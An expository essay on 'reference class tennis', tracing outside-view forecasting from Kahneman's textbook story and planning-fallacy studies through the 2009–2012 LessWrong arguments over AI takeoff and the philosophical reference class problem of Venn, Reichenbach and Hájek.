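# Reference class tennis in debates about AI risk

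## Outside views, base rates and the AI risk question

In reference class tennis, people who disagree about a forecast keep appealing to different sets of past cases, and neither side can show that its set is the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could be disastrous, named the pattern around 2010, during a dispute about AI. Some people in that dispute compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming or industry, and others compared it to the origin of life. Still others compared the people making the predictions to prophets who had announced a new world that never came. These comparisons lead to forecasts that contradict each other.

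A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. Both ideas are useful and fairly uncontroversial in ordinary forecasting, where the standard illustration is a story about a textbook.

### The textbook committee

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had met every Friday for about a year and had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

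One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development and knew of other teams that had started from scratch. Kahneman asked him how long those teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked how this team compared, he rated it slightly below average. Yet Fox had just written down a forecast as optimistic as everybody else's. He had not connected what he knew about other teams with his guess about his own until Kahneman asked.

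The team carried on regardless and finished the book eight years later, long after Kahneman had left. The ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. An inside view is a forecast made by reasoning about the details of the case at hand. The team's estimate of two years was an inside view, extrapolated from the number of chapters the book needed and the time the first two had taken. An outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar cases, without reasoning about the details of the new one. Fox's answer was an outside view. His reference class was the other curriculum teams, and the base rate of failure among them was 40 percent.

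The inside view went wrong partly because the early chapters were the easy ones and the team wrote them when its commitment was at its peak. Kahneman mainly blames events that nobody could have planned for, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Each of these is unlikely on its own, but a big project can fail in many ways. The advantage of the outside view is that the record of past projects already includes such delays, whether or not anyone can name their causes.

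People who retell Kahneman's story tend to leave out two qualifications. First, he treats the base rate as a starting point to be adjusted. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you would guess higher. Second, he doesn't count the eight years the textbook took as evidence for the outside view. He writes that such a close match was surely a fluke, and that the case for the method has to rest on the general argument that it will put you in the right ballpark, provided you have chosen the reference class properly. That condition was easy for the textbook team to meet, because the obvious class was other teams writing curricula.

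### Christmas shopping and student essays

Psychologists have better evidence for the planning fallacy than Kahneman's anecdote. The fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, surveyed 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those with a recorded finish took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7 percent finished by their best-estimate date. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and about half still finished later than they had predicted.

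Students who predicted a longer wait did take longer, though, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. So the students knew a good deal about their own theses that they could not have learned from a base rate, but their predictions were too short overall. In a later experiment in the same series, the researchers told some students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and those students showed no optimistic bias. When other people made the forecasts, they drew more on the past and overestimated how long the students would take.

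Two further results became stock examples in the argument about AI, largely because Yudkowsky retold them in his essay *Planning Fallacy*, which credits them to later work by Buehler and colleagues. In one experiment, people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who simply said when they expected to finish, gave an average of four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made the forecast worse and did not get the shopping done earlier. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, but they had not based their forecasts on this.

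Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) explains why asking students "when did you finish last time?" works so well by comparing each new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. There are many past cases, they resemble the next one about as closely as they resemble each other, and their outcomes are known. So you can predict well without understanding what goes on inside the student, because roughly the same forces are presumably at work each time.

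Some experimental evidence supports the requirement of similarity. In *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, Thomas and König (2018) had 40 students predict how long they would need to format a seven-page essay. Half had formatted the same essay a week earlier, and they predicted 33 minutes and took 30. The other half had built a toy castle in the earlier session, and they predicted 20 minutes and took 38. Building the castle seems to have helped very little, since people seeing the essay for the first time did about as badly, predicting 16 minutes and taking 34. In the follow-up experiments, similarity again reduced the error, but telling people their exact earlier time, or reminding them of it, made no difference. The study is therefore good evidence that the past case has to be of the right kind, but weaker evidence for the value of a written record.

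### Reference class forecasting

Planners have turned the outside view into a formal procedure called reference class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), sets it out in three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of past, similar projects.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how far each project overran its budget.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

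The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that the British transport ministry and Treasury both require planners to raise their cost estimates by "optimism bias uplifts" derived from forecasts of this kind. For example, if past rail projects typically cost 44 percent more than forecast, a new line estimated at £500 million goes into the budget at £720 million.

Most of the difficulty sits in the first step. Flyvbjerg's rule is that the class must be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable with the new project. These demands pull against each other, and the rule does not say which similarities count. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman give a nice example, which the online teaching chapter *The outside view* reproduces. A chemical company is thinking of building an olefin plant that uses a new processing technology. The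 natural reference class is existing olefin plants. But the company may get a better forecast from other chemical plants that were built around new technology, whatever they produce, because the newness may drive the outcome more than the product does. To see that, someone has to have a view about what makes chemical plants run over budget, and a view of that sort is already a piece of inside-view reasoning. (Philosophers know the general difficulty, that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, as the reference class problem.)

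The third step leaves room for judgment too. A planner may have good reason to think that a project will do better or worse than its class, and the question is how far to trust the reason. The usual statistical answer is a weighted average:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own guess − class average)

Here *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well past guesses of this type have matched outcomes. Suppose films in the reference class earn $40 million on average, a studio executive expects the next one to earn $95 million, and *r* is 0.6. The forecast is then 40 + 0.6 × 55, or $73 million. (Lovallo and Kahneman print $62 million because they apply the 0.6 to the class average instead of the guess, which would mean ignoring a perfectly reliable guess.) The forecast equals the base rate when *r* is 0 and the executive's guess when *r* is 1. Most real cases fall in between, and estimating *r*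 requires a record of past guesses and their results.

According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), such adjustments can let the original bias back into the forecast, so planners should make them only on strong evidence that the project differs from its predecessors. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) recommends reference class forecasting in general but treats it as inapplicable to nuclear plants whose designs are radically different from one another. Anyone who wants to avoid an unwelcome base rate can claim that their case is radically different, and occasionally the claim is true.

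### The question about AI

The dispute about AI risk is over whether AI systems far more capable than people might cause a catastrophe, possibly one as severe as human extinction, and how suddenly such systems could appear.

Much of the argument about suddenness concerns the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid growth in the ability of an AI that improves its own design. An AI that was good enough at designing AI could produce a better version of itself, which would be a better designer, and so on. Whether this process runs away depends on whether the AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. In the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, the runaway version was called "foom".

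Takeoff is a more general term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people can use it without believing in an intelligence explosion. They disagree about how fast takeoff will be, with guesses from days to decades, and about how concentrated it will be. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy. Both speed and concentration affect the danger. If takeoff lasts decades and involves thousands of firms, people can notice that systems are behaving badly and correct them. If a single system passes everyone else within a week, people may get only one chance to fix a serious fault.

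When this debate began, nobody had observed an advanced AI, so there was no system to test and no earlier takeoff to time. People had to rely on history or on theory, meaning long chains of reasoning about how a self-improving machine ought to behave. The planning studies gave grounds to be wary of theory, because a detailed forecast by someone who has thought hard about the particulars but never checked it against a record is a lot like a student's plan for an essay.

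But the historical record here contains far fewer cases than the record of student essays, and they are much less alike. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* treats twenty or thirty past projects as enough to start a reference class forecast. Hanson's class had perhaps four members: the arrival of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky's had two, the divide between non-life and life and the divide between evolution and human design. Two tram lines resemble each other far more than the first animal brains resemble the industrial revolution, so it is hard to say what population these events are a sample of.

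The outcome is also a problem, because human records cannot include a case of human extinction, whereas they routinely include the cost and delay of projects. Nor does anyone have a value for *r*. Forecasters have not made and checked dozens of predictions about events on this scale, so people cannot calculate how far a theory of self-improvement should move them from the base rate, even if they agreed on the base rate.

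The inside view is still risky. The textbook team's forecast failed because of problems nobody foresaw, and an unprecedented technology will presumably involve more of these than a textbook does. A person could reasonably conclude that both inside-view and outside-view forecasts about AI deserve little confidence. In practice, most people in the debate kept using history and chose the part that seemed to them most like AI.

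For example, one person might say that advanced AI is like farming and industry, so growth will speed up across the whole economy. Another might answer that it is like the origin of life, so anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. A third might compare it to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel and conclude that it will not come.

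## How the term arose and what it was meant to condemn

On 8 January 2010, a pseudonymous user called taw posted *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning where Yudkowsky was the main writer. Many readers there expected a singularity, roughly the arrival of superhuman AI and the upheaval that would follow. Many also had hopes for cryonics, freezing people at death so that future doctors might revive them. Taw asked how anyone who admired the outside view could believe in either.

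The post puts the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gives that class a success rate of 0%. It also gives 0% to promises of eternal life and to beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings. For predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having, the rate is tiny but might be above zero. The post doesn't list the cases it used, so the zeros are an impression of history that nobody could check.

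As taw saw it, readers could respond in three ways. They could accept the low odds, as he did; find a class in which superhuman AI looked probable, though he doubted that this would be productive; or explain what kind of question the outside view fails on and how anyone can answer such questions reliably without it.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that assigned all of taw's scepticism to the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past" and gave that class a success rate of zero as well. He wrote "PONG" and added that it was now taw's move in the wonderful game of reference class tennis. When another reader asked why the scepticism belonged in that class, Yudkowsky said that it didn't, and that he simply did not believe in the game. His comment was a parody, showing that taw's move could be made in the opposite direction in one line, without knowing anything more about AI.

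A commenter called Unknowns objected to the comment, pointing out that taw had never said the future would be just like the past, and that it could differ enormously from the past without containing superhuman AI. The objection is fair if you read the comment literally. But taw's own reference class has a similar weakness, since it is far from obvious that a forecast about software belongs with prophecies of a new world.

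Others continued the game anyway. CronoDAS observed that not much had changed between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the beginnings of human culture, and said he was returning the ball. AngryParsley pointed out that anyone who had reasoned this way 50,000 years ago would have missed everything since. taw replied that the argument only gives odds, and that the odds of something unprecedented happening in any particular stretch of time really are low.

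Yudkowsky summed up taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time". In his best defence, taw rejected the summary and said that highly unusual things do happen, but people hardly ever predict them reliably, however inevitable they look afterwards. His example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which he said nobody had predicted apart from people who predicted it every year. (A commenter disagreed, recalling that everyone he knew in the intelligence world in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union ten years at most.) On this reading, taw's claim was about forecasters, so a new invention that nobody saw coming would not refute it.

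A more damaging objection, from michaelsullivan, was that before any invention works, all earlier attempts at it have failed or there have been none. Choosing the class in taw's way therefore gives every new technology a success rate of zero, including those that later succeeded, so it can't help you tell aeroplanes from perpetual motion machines.

### Before "PONG"

Six weeks earlier, on 25 November 2009, taw had posted *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), and Yudkowsky commented underneath that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists end in "a game of reference class tennis". This November comment is the earliest use of the phrase with a reasonably firm date, but he may have used it before. He and Hanson had quarrelled that autumn in the comments of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and a reader later recalling these quarrels listed the phrase among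 the things people had been saying.

taw had described the problem himself in that November post, before he confidently used reference class forecasting against the singularity in January. His example was climate science. If you class climate scientists with mainstream science, you should mostly believe them, because mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. If you class them with "highly politicized science", you should trust them much less. And if you class their warnings with scientific predictions of doom, you should expect the doom not to arrive. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* concludes that someone who thought hard enough could find a plausible class for any conclusion, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing between them. taw made one exception, for cases where everyone agrees on the class in advance, as planners can when they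 forecast the cost of public projects. He asked whether the method could overcome this problem anywhere else.

Yudkowsky's comment suggests why people argue over reference classes. He thought that beliefs come partly from intuitions, which people can't inspect. When they try to share an intuition, they point to cases that look similar or to the examples from which they learned the pattern. If he is right, people usually choose a reference class after forming the belief, and proposing a different class won't change their minds because the belief never depended on the first one. His own rule was to stop comparing cases and examine cause and effect within the thing itself.

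CronoDAS thought this was often impossible. Suppose well-funded cranks insisted that a gold atom has 78 protons, not 79. A sixteen-year-old in a classroom could not look inside the atom and would have to judge which side was more credible. Yudkowsky answered that the student should then work out whose experimental results to trust. He thereby conceded part of the point, since the student would be judging people by their records. taw conceded nothing and estimated that even a fairly bad outside view beats the best inside view anyone can realistically expect.

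The dispute is older than the term. On 12 October 2005, on a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, told Hanson that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson had proposed taking every event that somebody predicted while insisting that it was unlike anything before it, and counting how many happened and how soon. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea what he would find when he chose that class, and asked why he had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of cases, so Hanson would have to decide case by case what counted, and a person's thesis tends to affect which cases come to mind. Kahneman's textbook team had faced neither problem, because its class was obvious.

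Yudkowsky refused to say what makes a reference class obvious. He thought a list of criteria would only give people more items to rationalise about, though he did write one seven years later.

Within hours Hanson (2005), under the same heading, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, warned against rejecting the outside view because it is imperfect. He argued that inside views go wrong so often that people usually do much better with an outside view, even a rough one. He compared it to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because people had scored linear models against experts on many cases, and forecasts about AI had no such record.

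### The case against stopping early

After taw's January post, Yudkowsky wrote up his objection at length in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He used "conversation halter" for a remark that is meant to end an argument and makes anyone who carries on look bad. He accepted that some arguments should end, for example because a series of replicated experiments has settled the matter, or because the other person started from something improbable and offered no evidence for it. He also thought that people who run out of time to argue should say so.

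He then asked what justifies you in no longer listening to a student who has a plan. In the essay's example, you have a file of well over a hundred student forecasts. A new student reports that she planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. You predict she will finish it one day early, and when she says that this time will be different, you offer her a bet.

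The file gives you good grounds for the prediction because its cases all come from the same source. It also gives you grounds for ignoring her reasons. In another 121 imagined cases, students became more optimistic when asked to picture the specifics, which is evidence that listening to her would make your forecast worse.

In his argument about AI, Hanson projected a new era of economic growth from the few earlier ones and expected the economy to double every week or two. Yudkowsky found this interesting but unconvincing, and he objected mainly to the advice that came with it. Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, and had suggested that people like inside views because they get to show off what they know. To support that advice, someone would have to show that forecasts of new growth eras get worse when forecasters think about how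 the new technology works. The evidence offered was about homework and Christmas shopping, and nobody had tested the claim on growth eras.

Yudkowsky objected only to some uses of the outside view. He accepted the planning studies and thought an outside view deserves respect when the new case is of the same kind as the past ones. He denied that Hanson or taw could claim the same respect for comparing AI to farming or to prophecy.

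To show how little such comparisons settle, he proposed a reference class of his own, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and then asked how anyone would find out which class was right. If one AI project improves itself and leaves the rest of the world behind, people will say that the event was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If growth speeds up across the whole economy instead, they will say the reverse. If nothing much happens, they will say that it resembled the apocalypse of Daniel and neither of the others. People need to know the outcome to tell which similarity mattered, but the outcome is what they wanted the class to predict.

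This is perhaps a little too strong. Evidence can arrive before the final outcome, for instance if many companies improve their AI at about the same pace. But there was hardly any such evidence in 2010, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody could pick the winner by comparing the classes.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to halt the conversation. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had said a good deal beyond projecting the next growth jump, and had kept the discussion going long after the June 2008 post Yudkowsky was quoting. His main criticism, he said, had always been that Yudkowsky reasoned with poorly grounded concepts.

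Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually make further argument look like a character flaw, a matter of pride and showing off. But he said that the 2008 post had done so, and that taw had done it more blatantly.

Another commenter distinguished trying to end a conversation from predicting that a certain kind of evidence will turn out to be weak. Hanson had made such a prediction but was still willing to hear the evidence. Hanson agreed that weak kinds of argument deserve a warning, and said that he had meant to warn against relying too much on the inside view and didn't object to people exploring it. Yudkowsky didn't think this helped much, because people who may discuss an argument but lose prestige by taking it seriously have hardly been given permission to use it.

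Hanson seems to have the better case on the narrow charge that he was ending the argument. His post asked readers to keep "a wary open mind", and he went on arguing for a year and a half. But Yudkowsky made a stronger complaint in the same thread, during an exchange about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend of those contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improves, and conclude that aliens will be extremely peaceful. In cases like these, he wrote, people search for a class that supports what they already believe and then call it the outside view. The name hides the reasoning behind the choice, even in a friendly conversation that nobody is trying to stop.

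### Google Maps and three marks of the game

In 2012 Yudkowsky used the term against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and had criticized the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to you, but it doesn't drive your car. A "tool AI" would likewise work out what to do and leave the decision to a person, which could make it much safer than an AI that acts on its own.

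Yudkowsky worried that the discussion relied on an analogy. Google Maps is nowhere near as complicated as a human brain, he said, and even existing software could be hard to understand. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 different algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended any given film. He also complained that everyone favoured a different precedent, such as farming and industry for Hanson, and technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate for the futurist Ray Kurzweil. By contrast, Yudkowsky could argue productively with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was much keener than he was on AIs that only answer questions. They would describe a particular design and discuss how it would work.

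When readers questioned the term, Yudkowsky defined it by three marks:

1. There are many possible reference classes, and everyone in the argument has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from the cited cases more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all.
3. The person citing the class does it in a way that discourages any answer, for example by saying that it always happens like that.

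taw's post about the singularity fits fairly well. He, Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a different class. Old prophecies of a new world resemble one another a good deal more than they resemble an argument about self-improving software. And a "consistent" success rate of 0% leaves little to discuss, since no fact about AI could raise it. Even so, taw asked for rival classes and kept answering objections, so he discouraged replies less than his numbers did.

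Karnofsky is a borderline case by Yudkowsky's own assessment. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people favoured different reference classes. He would argue strongly that a powerful AI differs from Google Maps more than Google Maps differs from Yelp, but he called this a legitimate point of dispute. He saw only small and quite forgivable traces of Karnofsky discouraging an answer, and admitted that he would have to look up the exact words.

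Karnofsky's reply suggests that even this was harsh. He guessed that the people behind the Netflix algorithm had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations and had used them to improve it. He said he might look into it, and that it would help if the Singularity Institute gave detailed examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed. Yudkowsky had said he wanted roughly this kind of discussion of particulars.

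The two cases also show that some marks matter more than others. Rival classes prove very little, because anyone can make one up, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote "PONG" and as a student who disliked her record of late homework could do. Poor fit is the serious charge, but to measure it you have to decide which differences count, and Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about that. Google Maps is a decent precedent if what matters is that a program shows its results to a person who then decides, but a poor one if what matters is how complicated the program is.

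### A label that could end the argument

One commenter objected to the definition. He had grown fond of the phrase and had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's attacks on the outside view. But he noticed that the new definition covered only people who were wrong and behaving irrationally, so it excluded anyone who correctly compared a new case with past ones. When Karnofsky said that he and Yudkowsky had different views of how best to do "what you call 'reference class tennis'", he must have meant that he was making sound comparisons and the label didn't apply. The commenter said he would now be far more hesitant to use the phrase because it had become a way to stop people thinking about outside views. Another reader called it a slur on the other side's argument, but allowed that such slurs are sometimes justified.

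The commenter also joked that Yudkowsky is almost always right when he attacks an outside view, and that since he was attacking one again, his opponents were probably confused. One could reply to this argument by shouting "Reference class tennis!"

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis himself while pretending not to, because he had in effect put AI in the class of things that people understand best by discussing details and ignoring how similar things turned out. Someone answered that atheism isn't a religion and bald isn't a hair colour. That reply works if Yudkowsky was only declining to offer a class, but he was also claiming that reasoning about causes would do better here, and a sceptic can ask how often such reasoning has worked before. In 2009, taw had already asked whether there was any evidence that vague causal predictions beat chance.

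The objection to the definition looks largely right. Many useful terms, such as "begging the question", contain a verdict, but whoever uses one should explain why it applies. If you say "reference class tennis" and explain why Google Maps is a bad guide to advanced AI, only the explanation counts against the comparison, and using the term without one just stops the conversation.

The meaning had also shifted. In November 2009 the phrase described something two people do together, often honestly, when their intuitions clash, but by 2012 it described a fault in one of them. The older sense is easier to apply fairly because you can recognise the exchange without knowing anybody's motives. In at least one later discussion the phrase appears in that milder sense, for a trap facing people who don't know how far to trust their own reasoning. They turn to the history of similar disputes for help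 and find they disagree about which disputes were similar.

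## Why past cases alone cannot choose the class

The people arguing on LessWrong had run into the reference class problem, which logicians have known about since the nineteenth century. Insurers face it with every customer and still make money, but their methods don't carry over to an event that would be the first of its kind.

### John Smith goes to Madeira

The English logician John Venn described the problem in a book on probability first published in 1866. In his example, you want to know whether John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer, will live another year. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Examining Smith more closely won't tell you which figure applies to him, because he belongs equally to all three classes.

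Venn thought the problem of choosing a class was mild when the classes are nested. You can then follow Flyvbjerg's advice to planners and narrow the class while enough cases remain, and people who do this sensibly will usually get similar answers.

The problem is much worse when the classes overlap without one containing the other. Suppose that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who go benefit. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so the two rates support opposite answers about whether he should go.

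He can learn little from the two tables. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have gone to Madeira, and that 100 people are on both lists. Both tables would be correct whether Madeira helped all 100 or harmed them all. If it helped them, they are the one in ten English people who benefited, and the consumptives it harmed were all foreigners. If it harmed them, they are the one in ten consumptives who did badly there.

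Most people would guess that John Smith's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace does. Venn agreed but pointed out that this guess relies on knowledge from outside the tables.

An insurer could charge John Smith by either table and come out right on average if the mix of customers stayed the same. Venn noted that it would not, because consumptive English people would soon learn which description got them the cheaper policy. The insurer would do better to collect figures on consumptive English people and use those for them instead. Someone forecasting the arrival of advanced AI can do neither, because there is only one case to forecast and there are no past cases where the proposed classes overlap.

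### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned advice like Venn's into a rule, which Fetzer (1977) quotes in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*. The rule is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means using statistics on 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. One can ignore any property that makes no difference to the frequency, such as his initials.

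Reichenbach thought that probability was a frequency in a long series of events, so a single event strictly had no probability. A forecaster could only assign it the frequency of a class it belonged to. Reichenbach accepted that the answer would therefore depend on what the forecaster happened to know, since the available records determined which class could be used.

The rule works well for life insurance, but each added detail removes cases, and a full description removes all but the original. Fetzer's example is the last time he had tried to start his car, a 1970 Audi with a Kentucky licence plate and 88,358.4 miles on the odometer. He tried it on a misty morning in March 1976, half an hour after a cup of coffee, and it would not start. No other event fits that description, so there is no frequency to look up. You also cannot tell from this one event which details mattered. Fetzer suspects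 moisture in the distributor and rules out his flannel overshirt because he knows something about cars.

A class can run out of members well before the description is complete. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 people in the audience, of whom only 10 paid. Alfred was there. As a member of the audience, he has a 99 percent chance of being a gatecrasher. But he is also a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts present paid, which makes it 10 percent. He is Canadian too, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes it 33 percent. Reichenbach's rule points to Canadian former scouts, and Alfred is the only one. (The printed numbers settle the case by accident. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone must be on both lists, and that can only be Alfred.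 With eleven or more payers the puzzle returns.)

In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn describes the common view, following Reichenbach, that you can't infer anything when two classes conflict and nobody has data on their overlap. He argues that a reasonable conclusion is often still possible. Even if he is right, he starts with accurate frequencies for both classes, which nobody arguing about AI has.

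The 2020 LessWrong post *Multitudinous outside views* narrows a class in the same way to estimate Kim Jong-un's chances of staying alive. You could start with North Korean men of his age or with his family, but dictators seem more relevant, and dictators of small countries more relevant still. You end up with dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, a class that contains only Kim Jong-un.

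AI raises the same problem as John Smith in Madeira. If you start with events after which the world economy grew much faster, and require that people brought the event about, you have farming and industry left. If you also require that the new thing can redesign itself, you have nothing. Under Reichenbach's rule, you then back up to a class with enough members, but the rule doesn't specify which requirement to drop. If you drop self-redesign, you are back with farming and industry, as Hanson was. If you care most about the appearance of a new kind of designer, you get something like Yudkowsky's class. If you keep only the fact that people are predicting a transformed world, you get taw's. None of these classes sits inside another, so none is the narrowest.

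Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that choosing a reference class is harder for some events than for others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Political crises are harder, and human extinction from AI is harder still. People have tried classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tell us nothing about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, since we could learn from accidents how often safety measures fail. But it is hard to see how to get a probability of extinction from any of the three.

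### Does it help to treat probability as belief?

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem extends beyond frequentists such as Reichenbach. He claims that each of the main theories of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, either has its own version of the problem or escapes it by giving no useful guidance.

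One theory holds that a probability is a person's degree of confidence. In its loosest form, it requires only that your degrees of confidence fit together. For example, your confidence in rain and your confidence in no rain must add up to 100 percent. This version avoids the reference class problem because it allows you to be either 1 percent or 90 percent confident of an AI catastrophe. If you add the sensible requirement that confidence should follow the known frequencies, you have to choose which frequencies, and that is the reference class problem again.

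Hájek thinks part of the problem can be dissolved. The chance of dying in Madeira given that you are English is one quantity, and the chance given that you are consumptive is another. They don't contradict each other, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. On this view every probability is conditional on something, so nobody needs to find John Smith's one true probability of dying there. But Smith still has to decide whether to get on the boat, and Hájek concedes that it remains open which conditional probability should guide him.

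### How membership decides the forecast

A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that an outcome has happened *s* times in *n* past cases. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that it will happen next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every underlying frequency from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before you saw any cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a few cases that all turned out the same way can't produce a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

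As an illustration, let the outcome be a sudden change that leaves the old world behind, and let three people count cases:

| Past cases counted | Times it happened | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 announcements of a new world | 0 | 1/102, about 1% |
| 3 earlier technologies | 0 | 1/5, or 20% |
| 2 great divides in the history of life and design | 2 | 3/4, or 75% |

All three people used the same formula and, we assume, counted correctly, so they disagree only about which cases belong on the list. With no cases, the formula gives 50 percent for any question. That number comes entirely from the two imaginary cases, though it looks like a respectable estimate.

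A single case can also change the estimate from a small class a lot. If someone persuades the third person to add one more case, in which the change never came, the estimate falls from 75 percent to 60. A second such case lowers it to 50. Two more failures would barely change the estimate of the person with 100 announcements.

Laplace's rule also assumes that you picked the cases without regard to how they turned out. A list of great divides badly violates this assumption because it includes only events that proved to be divides. The list would need to include the developments that looked just as promising at the time but came to little, and nobody knows how many there were. A list of failed prophecies has the opposite bias if people remember them because they failed.

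### Mixing the classes

If no single class is right, an obvious remedy is to use several. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends this, and experienced forecasters commonly do it. You give each class a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the estimate from one class and each *w* is its weight. Suppose two people accept the same three estimates for some AI catastrophe: 1 percent, 10 percent and 60 percent. One is sceptical and chooses weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so her forecast is 0.7 + 2.5 + 3.0, or about 6 percent. The other is worried and chooses 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so his forecast is 0.1 + 2.0 + 42.0, or about 44 percent.

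These numbers are invented, but the spread is plausible. Freitas-Groff (2023) found that different ways of combining reference classes gave starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Mixing does have one benefit, in that it stops people from giving the other side's class zero weight. Nearly half of the sceptic's 6 percent comes from the class to which she gave a weight of only 0.05. If she raised that weight to 0.10 and lowered the weight of the 1 percent class by the same amount, her forecast would rise to about 9 percent. So a person who thinks the alarming comparison is probably wrong may still have reason to worry.

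Someone still has to choose the weights, and even equal weights are not neutral, because the forecast then depends on how the classes are divided. Equal weights give about 24 percent here. If someone splits the 1 percent class into religious and secular prophecies, each with the same 1 percent, there are four classes and the forecast drops to 18 percent, even though only the grouping has changed.

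You might instead give more weight to the sorts of class that have led to good forecasts before, but this requires another choice of reference class. Somebody has to decide whether the track record should cover earlier choices about new technologies, economic growth or extinctions. If you settle that by looking at how well people have chosen track records in the past, you need a class of those choices too, and so on without end.

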